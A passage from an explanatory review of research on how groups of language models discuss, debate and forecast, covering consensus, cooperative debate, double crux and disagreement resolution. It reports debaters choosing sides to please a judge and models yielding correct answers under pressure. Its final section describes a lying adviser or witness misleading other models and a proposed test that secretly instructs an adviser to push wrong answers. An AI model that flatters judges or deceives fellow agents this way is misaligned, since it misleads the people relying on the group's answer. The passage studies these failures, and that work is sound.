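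The evidence for even this small gain is weak. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not be after a strict correction for testing four set-ups. The experiment also didn't test whether models improved by reconsidering their forecasts alone, and in other experiments reconsidering accounted for much of the apparent benefit of discussion. But groups of copies of the same model had the same chance to reconsider and didn't improve, so reconsidering is unlikely to explain the gain in mixed groups.

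Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to help most when each model held different information. It didn't, apparently because the information was of little use. Models that received it did not forecast statistically significantly better than models that received none. But the test was imprecise. For models in mixed groups, the estimated benefit of having all three pieces of information was 0.038, almost twice the benefit of discussion, and the margin of error was larger than the estimate. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would benefit from pooling useful information.

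### Giving each copy different evidence

Li and colleagues tested this directly with 250 Polymarket questions and up to 20 documents per question. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini made the forecasts. In the main set-up, all three read the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and each read a different part of the rest. The copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities.

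| What the copies read | What they exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | Probabilities and arguments | 0.1815 |
| All documents | Arguments only | 0.1649 |
| Partly different documents | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| Partly different documents | Probabilities only | 0.1687 |
| Partly different documents | Arguments only | 0.1647 |

The ordinary group discussion in the first row was clearly the worst. After one round, the copies' disagreement had shrunk by about three-quarters, and their errors were almost perfectly correlated. Dividing the documents among the copies prevented most of this damage, even when they exchanged nothing. Discussion then improved the score by only another 0.005, which could be chance.

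Hiding the probabilities worked just as well on these questions, even when all the copies read the same documents. On 231 questions from another test, however, groups with divided documents did better than groups that only hid their probabilities (0.221 against 0.243). Copies seem to move toward a probability when they see one, whereas they can evaluate an argument. This fits the theoretical warning that models may treat one another's answers as votes.

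These forecasts were still not very good. The event happened in 23.2 percent of the Polymarket questions, and someone who knew this and answered 23.2 percent every time would have scored 0.1782. That is better than the ordinary discussion and only slightly worse than the best version. Li and colleagues also found that the models were too confident that events would happen. A formula that pulled forecasts toward 30 percent improved the best version's score to 0.1575 and the ordinary discussion's to 0.1650, leaving a difference too small to rule out chance.

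Copies of a model can benefit from one another if they have read different things. Using different models is another way to get errors that don't coincide, and it helps even when all the models have the same information.

### Counting disks, judging papers and predicting football

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues studied short chats between models, following a procedure that earlier researchers had used with people. First, each model answers alone and gives a brief reason. Then groups of three discuss the question until they agree. Finally, each model reads the whole conversation and answers again in private, and can keep its first answer, adopt the group's or choose another. The groups combined Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all small, cheap models.

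In the first task, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589, and a one-euro coin beside the jar showed the scale. Because the numbers varied so much, the researchers measured errors as ratios, so guessing twice the true number counted the same as guessing half of it. A typical first estimate was off by a factor of about 3.0. Averaging the three estimates in a group reduced this to about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. The models' private answers afterward were about as accurate as the group's.

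In another version, the models saw the other two estimates but couldn't talk. Their new estimates were better than their first ones but worse than those of the groups that talked. Even so, an error by a factor of 2.5 means someone looking at 200 disks might say 80 or 500.

For the second task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 10. The conference had selected half of them for talks and rejected the other half, which were of similar length. The researchers removed the authors' names and the acknowledgments, which can reveal whether a paper was accepted. The groups' ratings predicted the conference's decisions better than the average of their members' first ratings did. Most models then repeated the group's rating in private, which could mean that the discussion had persuaded them or that they were deferring to the agreed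 number.

Small groups also did better than the average of their members when they monitored an AI agent for harmful behavior.

### As good as a betting market?

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the models' World Cup forecasts with those of people who had money at stake. For each of the 44 events, they used the Polymarket price just before the round began as the market's estimate of each team's chances. They then looked at the probabilities that the models and the market gave to the market's favorite.

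Combining the forecasts of four groups beat averaging twelve independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. The groups' accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from the market's. This is remarkable because the models could not search the web and their training data ended before the tournament draw, so they knew nothing of the latest injuries, line-ups or results.

But 44 events are too few to show that the groups were as good as the market. The favorite won 35 of them, so any forecaster who leaned toward the favorites would have done well, and only nine upsets could reveal a bad forecast. The average of the independent forecasts wasn't significantly worse than the market either, even though those forecasters had year-old information and the market was closer to the outcome in 30 of the 44 events. The test may be too small to detect a difference.

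A larger test at the same tournament, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), used better-informed models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and forecast all 104 matches without discussing them with each other. The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors for the three possible outcomes (a win for either team or a draw), so lower scores are better. Giving each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.667. The models scored between 0.471 and 0.483, slightly worse than the market's 0.469.

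Ding and colleagues also found that favorites did better at this World Cup than the betting odds implied, so forecasters who gave favorites higher probabilities would have scored better even without knowing more. If discussion made the small models more confident, as it did many of the human judges described earlier, that could explain part of the groups' advantage over simple averaging.

Evidence from other subjects also suggests that models are not equal to a market. Douven asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and told them to rely only on what they had learned in training. For a fair comparison, he used the market price on the date each model's training data ended. The models were still much less accurate than the market.

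The same study shows why the questions have to be new. On the main set of questions, many of which had been settled before some models finished training, large commercial models seemed 35.8 percent better than small ones. On questions settled after all 15 models had finished training, the difference was only 8.9 percent, so much of the apparent skill was probably memory. A discussion could also look successful if one model remembered the outcome and told the others.

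### Different models, and the problem of the best one

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also formed groups of three copies of the same model. For all three models, discussion among copies was no better than averaging their first answers, both on the disks and on a sample of 20 papers. The mixed groups improved on both tasks. Together with the results of Schneider and Schramm and the better record of diverse judge panels, this suggests that discussion is more useful when the members are likely to make different mistakes.

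But a mixed group also includes weaker members. On the disks, the average of Gemini's independent estimates and groups made up only of Gemini copies were both more accurate than the mixed groups. Gemini also beat the mixed groups at predicting the World Cup. On the papers, Claude's independent ratings were better than the groups', while Gemini's were worse. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues call this "expert dominance", meaning that one member is consistently better than the others, whose shared mistakes pull the group's answer away from the truth.

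Discussion among different models therefore did better than averaging their answers but worse than using the best model alone. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, since it changed with the task. Using a group avoids the risk of relying on the worst model, though the group won't do as well as its best member.

Using a group of models reduces the risk of relying on a poor one, but this matters less when developers can test the models first. They could have tested the models on a few jars whose contents they had counted and found that Gemini was the best at estimating disks. They could likewise compare forecasters on earlier tournaments. Groups are more useful for new kinds of questions, where developers have no past results to compare.

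The three models were also chosen to be similar in cost and ability, which is the most favorable case for a group. If one member were a much larger model, it would be clear which one to trust, and the experiments with strong and weak models suggest that the others could make its answers worse. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues leave open whether the strongest models would gain anything from such conversations. The closest evidence is the 4 percent improvement that Schneider and Schramm measured with models that exchanged their reasons only once.

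### Arguing for and against one's own opinion

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates on questions that, unlike forecasts, will never be settled by events. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others called for opinions on public controversies.

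To find out what the debaters believed, the researchers first put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the question and dropped it if any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145 of the original 300 questions.

Each debater then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its views, and chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge would face a judge who favored vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge, but this tendency nearly disappeared when they had no description. With a description, Claude and Gemini switched sides more often when they argued alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had an opponent.

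The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character that the debaters had read about. The experiment therefore shows that the debaters tried to please the judge, but not whether their attempts would have worked.

When the debaters argued both sides of every question before this judge, they were more persuasive defending their own beliefs. In a different test, another model, GPT-5, compared single arguments by the same debater and more often rated those against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who find lying demanding and tend to tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie.

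The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation for why debaters were more persuasive when defending the side they believed in. When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on average, whoever was defending it. The judge probably shared many of the debaters' opinions because its training resembled theirs, so the side a debater believed in would tend to win even if the debater argued no better for it.

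Having everyone argue both sides doesn't remove this problem, because the judge still favors the same side. Comparing two debaters who hold opposite beliefs but defend the same side would be more informative. If the one who believed in that side still won more often, the belief itself would be the likelier cause.

The choice between asking a judge which side is right and asking which side argued better also affects training. Researchers can check which approach brings the judge closer to the truth on factual questions, but not on moral ones. A developer who rewards debaters by either standard on moral questions is therefore choosing what kind of debater to train.

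When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing of models. It could answer everything the first speaker had said in that round, and the first speaker could not answer its final speech. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage.

### Agreeing without changing the answer

On factual tests, models often gave up correct answers when others disagreed. Opinions seem to be much more stable, although the language of a discussion can suggest otherwise. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 political and social questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Two or three models answered independently and then replied to one another. With each reply, a model also rated how far it agreed with the message it answered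 and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other models saw only the reply.

Qian varied the tone by telling a model at some turns to look for common ground and at others to challenge the other position and avoid agreeing without a good reason. Models strongly agreed with 71 to 96 percent of the messages after friendly instructions, depending on the group, and with 10 to 19 percent after hostile ones. A model from another developer read the replies without knowing the ratings or the instructions, and its judgments matched the ratings fairly well.

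Models ended with the answer they had started with in 92 to 97 percent of cases. Models in groups of three changed their answers no more often than models in pairs. Mixing models from different developers led to more open disagreement but not to more changes of answer.

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Thinking Machines' Inkling both completely rejected the statement that university matters more for boys. Terra still objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

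Such initial agreement may explain much of the stability. Even without instructions about tone, models strongly agreed with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they received, so in many cases they probably had little reason to change their positions. Qian therefore added a test that secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion. The table compares how the other model responded with what happened at the same point in the ordinary debates.

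| Response | Ordinary debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with the message | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leaned toward disagreeing with it | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its own answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Opposing arguments made the discussion far more quarrelsome but changed few answers, though they affected some models' confidence in their reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement at 6.8 after reading neutral filler text and at 5.5 after reading the opposing argument. Inkling's rating barely changed.

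When a model strongly agreed with an objection, it always changed its answer in groups made up only of OpenAI models, and did so 55 percent of the time in mixed groups. But there were only 55 such concessions in about 2,000 turns. In one of them, the objection pointed out how people normally understand the survey question, which the model had overlooked.

Qian suspects such surprises are rare when all the models start from the same prompt and general knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree. The forecasting experiment with divided documents supports this advice. The advice is harder to apply to questions of value, where people often know the same facts but weigh them differently.

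### Judging a discussion that has no answer key

Judging whether a model was right to keep or change its opinion requires some standard to compare the opinion with. One possible standard is the model's record on similar questions whose answers become known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that AI forecasters will match the best human ones around late 2026, but leaves open whether that accuracy would extend to vaguer questions about the distant future. For moral questions, there is no such record.

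Researchers can at least check whether an answer is consistent. This is worth doing because an answer that depends on the question's wording hardly counts as a view, and the rewording test removed more than half of the moral and political questions. But passing the test proves little, since a forecaster who says 50 percent to everything is consistent, and so is a prejudiced judge who always favors the same side.

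A model may also be consistent only because its earlier answer is still in the conversation. Qian found that Qwen assigned its chosen answer a probability of 46 percent when given only the question, and 93 percent once the conversation included that answer. Asking again in a fresh conversation avoids this effect.

An answer that survives strong objections seems to deserve more trust than one nobody has challenged, unless the model would have kept it whatever the objection. That may be the main reason the survey answers survived nearly everything, including opposition produced on request. An answer can also lose only because its opponent spoke last. Changes in a model's reasons are more informative. If a model drops two bad arguments and can still defend its conclusion, as Inkling did, the discussion has improved the case for that conclusion even though the answer is the same. Someone still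 has to decide which arguments were bad, and on moral questions that judgment may be disputed.

Agreement between different models can mislead when it is used in place of an answer key. In the World Cup study by Ding and colleagues, four models from four developers favored the same result in 92 percent of the matches. When all four agreed, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. Their probabilities followed the betting odds so closely that the researchers describe them as largely restating the market's view.

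With opinions, the common source is harder to see because it lies in the models' similar training. Recording the models' answers before they talk and giving them different material to read helps keep them from copying one another. But if they all then reject the same statement, it may be wrong, or they may all have learned to reject it in training.

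## Looking for the point of disagreement together

A debater can succeed by persuading the judge, and a model that has to reach consensus can succeed by agreeing, even when they are wrong. Some researchers therefore want models to cooperate by working out exactly where they differ and which of them has better evidence on that point. The forecasting groups that chatted until they agreed also cooperated, but nobody asked them to identify the point in dispute.

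Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyze both incentives in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They compare competitive debate to cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Debaters have no reason to be informative if the judge ignores them, and the judge is right to ignore them if they aren't informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The judge then does no better than if it had read only the two models' first answers and reasons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competition can do better, but it isn't guaranteed to.

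The pressure to agree also leads models to drop objections that the judge needed to hear. Chen and colleagues prove that even an ideal judge can't do better without these objections than with the full record, and will do worse if the objections would have changed the verdict.

Chen and colleagues propose an incentive that values each message by how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. They prove that this incentive is at least as good as the other two. However, the proof compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of cooperation, so part of the ranking comes from that choice. Nobody can calculate such a reward without knowing the right answer. In their experiments, the models receive instructions to cooperate but no reward.

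### Cooperative instructions in practice

The ColMAD method still has two sides and a judge. Two models answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, each defends its own answer. In doing so, each model must name two to four checks that could settle the question, apply them to both sides, acknowledge the opponent's strongest correct point, and admit one way its own argument might fail.

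The task was to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error. The table gives the average over three types of response and ten runs of a measure called F2, multiplied by 100:

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms)

The model named first in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
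| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points and consensus-seeking discussion by up to 2.6 points. It did better than the stronger model alone in three of four comparisons. Competitive debate scored lower partly because its models had to debate every response, even when they agreed about it. Skipping the debate when they agreed improved its scores, but they stayed below ColMAD's.

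F2 is a lenient measure here, because about 62 percent of the responses contained an error and F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. A program that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any score in the table.

In an earlier single run, GPT-4o-mini and Llama checked 140 mathematics problems written by GPT-4, 87 of which had errors. ColMAD caught all 87 but also flagged 48 of the 53 sound problems. Competitive debate caught 56 and flagged 28 sound ones. ColMAD was therefore right on 66 percent of the problems and competitive debate on 58 percent, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4o-mini alone and 62 percent for flagging everything. Competition seems to have reduced accuracy, but it is less clear that cooperation beat working alone.

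### What a crux is

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a technique called double crux at its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim, called the crux, that they also disagree about. Either person would change their mind about the first claim if they changed their mind about the crux. In CFAR's example, they disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms, and their crux might be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally, the crux is more concrete and easier to investigate than the original claim.

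Suppose one model says that March 1, 1900 was a Thursday and another says it was a Friday. Both know that January 1 was a Monday and count forward from there. The model that says Thursday counts 59 days, and the one that says Friday counts 60, because it assumes that February had 29 days. The crux is whether 1900 was a leap year.

The judge only needs to look up the leap year rule, not work out the calendar. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and 1900 is not. The judge should also confirm that this settles the question. Since 59 days are eight weeks and three days, the answer is Thursday.

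This works only if the models are right about everything they agree on. If they had both started from the wrong day in January, they could resolve their disagreement correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### Disagreement resolution step by step

Disagreement resolution is the method Jiang and colleagues used when they let two models talk about the 24 puzzle until they agreed. It works as follows:

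1. Two strong models, the advisers, answer a question independently and give their reasons.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasons and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, it compares the two arguments and states whether its own, the other's or neither is stronger.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, restates its reasons and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
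5. The advisers repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree, for at most five rounds.
6. A weaker judge confirms or overrides the agreed answer. If the advisers still disagree, the judge decides whose reasoning is stronger.

In the 24 puzzle, the crux emerged in the third round, when Claude Sonnet 4 listed the question of whether a solution must use all four numbers. A judge could settle that just by reading the rules and counting the sevens in 3 × 7 + 3. But the advisers agreed in the same round, so the judge didn't need to settle it.

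Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. They chose questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the judges and tests.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Stronger adviser alone | Two advisers, no exchange | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
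|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution scored 62.1 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for debate, but debate is a weak baseline here. Picking between the two advisers' answers at random would have been right half the time, and always trusting the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge did better when the advisers never interacted.

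Jiang and colleagues ran another test that gives better evidence for the method. They discarded questions until each adviser was right about half the time, so always trusting the same one would score about 50 percent. Averaged over the same 12 combinations of advisers, judges and tests, disagreement resolution scored 58.8 percent and debate 42.4 percent. With disagreement resolution, the advisers were therefore moving toward the truth, not just toward whichever of them was usually right.

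The judge contributed little to this. The advisers agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it saw. Only 12 unresolved disputes reached it. In practice, the method was a discussion between two models followed by almost automatic approval. The results therefore can't show whether a weak judge is good at settling an isolated crux.

The judge also approved nearly every wrong answer that the advisers agreed on. GPT-4o switched its answer especially often, going from wrong to right in 50 percent of its turns and from right to wrong in 36 percent. Stronger judges gained less from having the advisers agree first. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 points lower for the stronger ones.

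Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution is better than debate for weak enough judges, provided that the advisers' confidence is accurate. If the average squared error of each adviser's confidence is at most β, both end up right in at least this share of cases:

1 − 8β

In the experiment, high confidence counted as 75 percent, so even an adviser that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of 0.0625. At that value, the theorem guarantees only 50 percent, which is too weak a guarantee to explain the results.

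### Can models find their cruxes?

Models would save time if they could name the crux of a disagreement before arguing. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* by having GPT-5.4-nano forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which each pair differed. They also gave the model all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and asked it to predict those questions.

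For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux. One actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When the researchers grouped similar cruxes, only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual crux, whereas shuffling the two labels at random would have produced 39.2 percent. The result was much closer to chance for cruxes that the model extracted from a single finished forecast, with 18.8 percent of groups mixed, compared with 25.1 percent under random shuffling.

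This supports having models answer first and then compare their reasons, as in disagreement resolution. But the forecasts came from copies of one small model, and the comparison counted every crux equally, regardless of how much it would have changed the forecast.

### If one of the models is dishonest

CFAR lists good faith among the requirements for double crux. Jiang and colleagues likewise assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is dishonest.

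Supporters of debate have good reason to reject that comparison. Debate gives a liar an opponent who gains by exposing the lie, and an honest opponent keeps objecting to the end. Some debate protocols also have proofs that honesty can win under certain conditions. Disagreement resolution has neither such an opponent nor such proofs. A dishonest adviser only has to persuade one partner, who has instructions to look for merit in the other position, and the judge will then almost certainly approve.

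Opposition doesn't remove every danger, though. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can stay honest and within the rules while disclosing information it shouldn't. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the honest side's objections didn't help much, since the judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers.

A direct test could reuse the 620 questions. Researchers would secretly instruct the adviser that has the wrong answer to get it accepted, then pair it with the same honest partner and compare disagreement resolution, debate and no exchange. The debate score might change little, because one debater was already defending a wrong answer. The test would show whether disagreement resolution loses its 13-point lead. In a harder version, researchers would train the dishonest adviser to get wrong answers accepted.

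Nobody appears to have run this experiment. In the closest test by Jiang and colleagues, an adviser wrote up to four versions of each message and its partner picked the most persuasive one, whether or not it was true. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67 and 71 percent, but both advisers were still supposed to look for the right answer.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that other cooperative discussions, about ethical questions and news, lost up to 72 percent of the facts needed to understand the issue. They also report that a single malicious participant could introduce misinformation.

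Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from one liar in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Five copies of a model each knew part of a story about an object that characters moved from place to place, and together they had to work out where it ended up. The researchers used 120 stories and three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When all five copies were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5 percent of runs. When one important witness lied, the figure was 14.2 percent. (Both figures leave out the vote of the copy in the witness's role.)

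In one story, Lucas moves a turnip from a green bottle to a green pantry, where it stays. Hannah sees this but claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle. Lucas can report the move to the pantry but can't prove that nothing happened afterward. If the debate were about a calculation or a text that both sides could read, the honest side could check the lie against it. This experiment is therefore harder for the honest participants than a test of resolving disagreements would be.

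A lying witness could mislead the group even after leaving. With GPT-5.5, the group found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness left without saying anything, but in only 37 when the witness left after giving false testimony. The honest copies kept repeating the false testimony to one another.

Yan and colleagues also had three outside copies read the finished discussions, as a judge would. A majority of these copies chose the false place in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but they found the true place about as often (32 runs against 31). Reading a cooperative discussion from outside made the copies more cautious but no better at telling which witness was lying.
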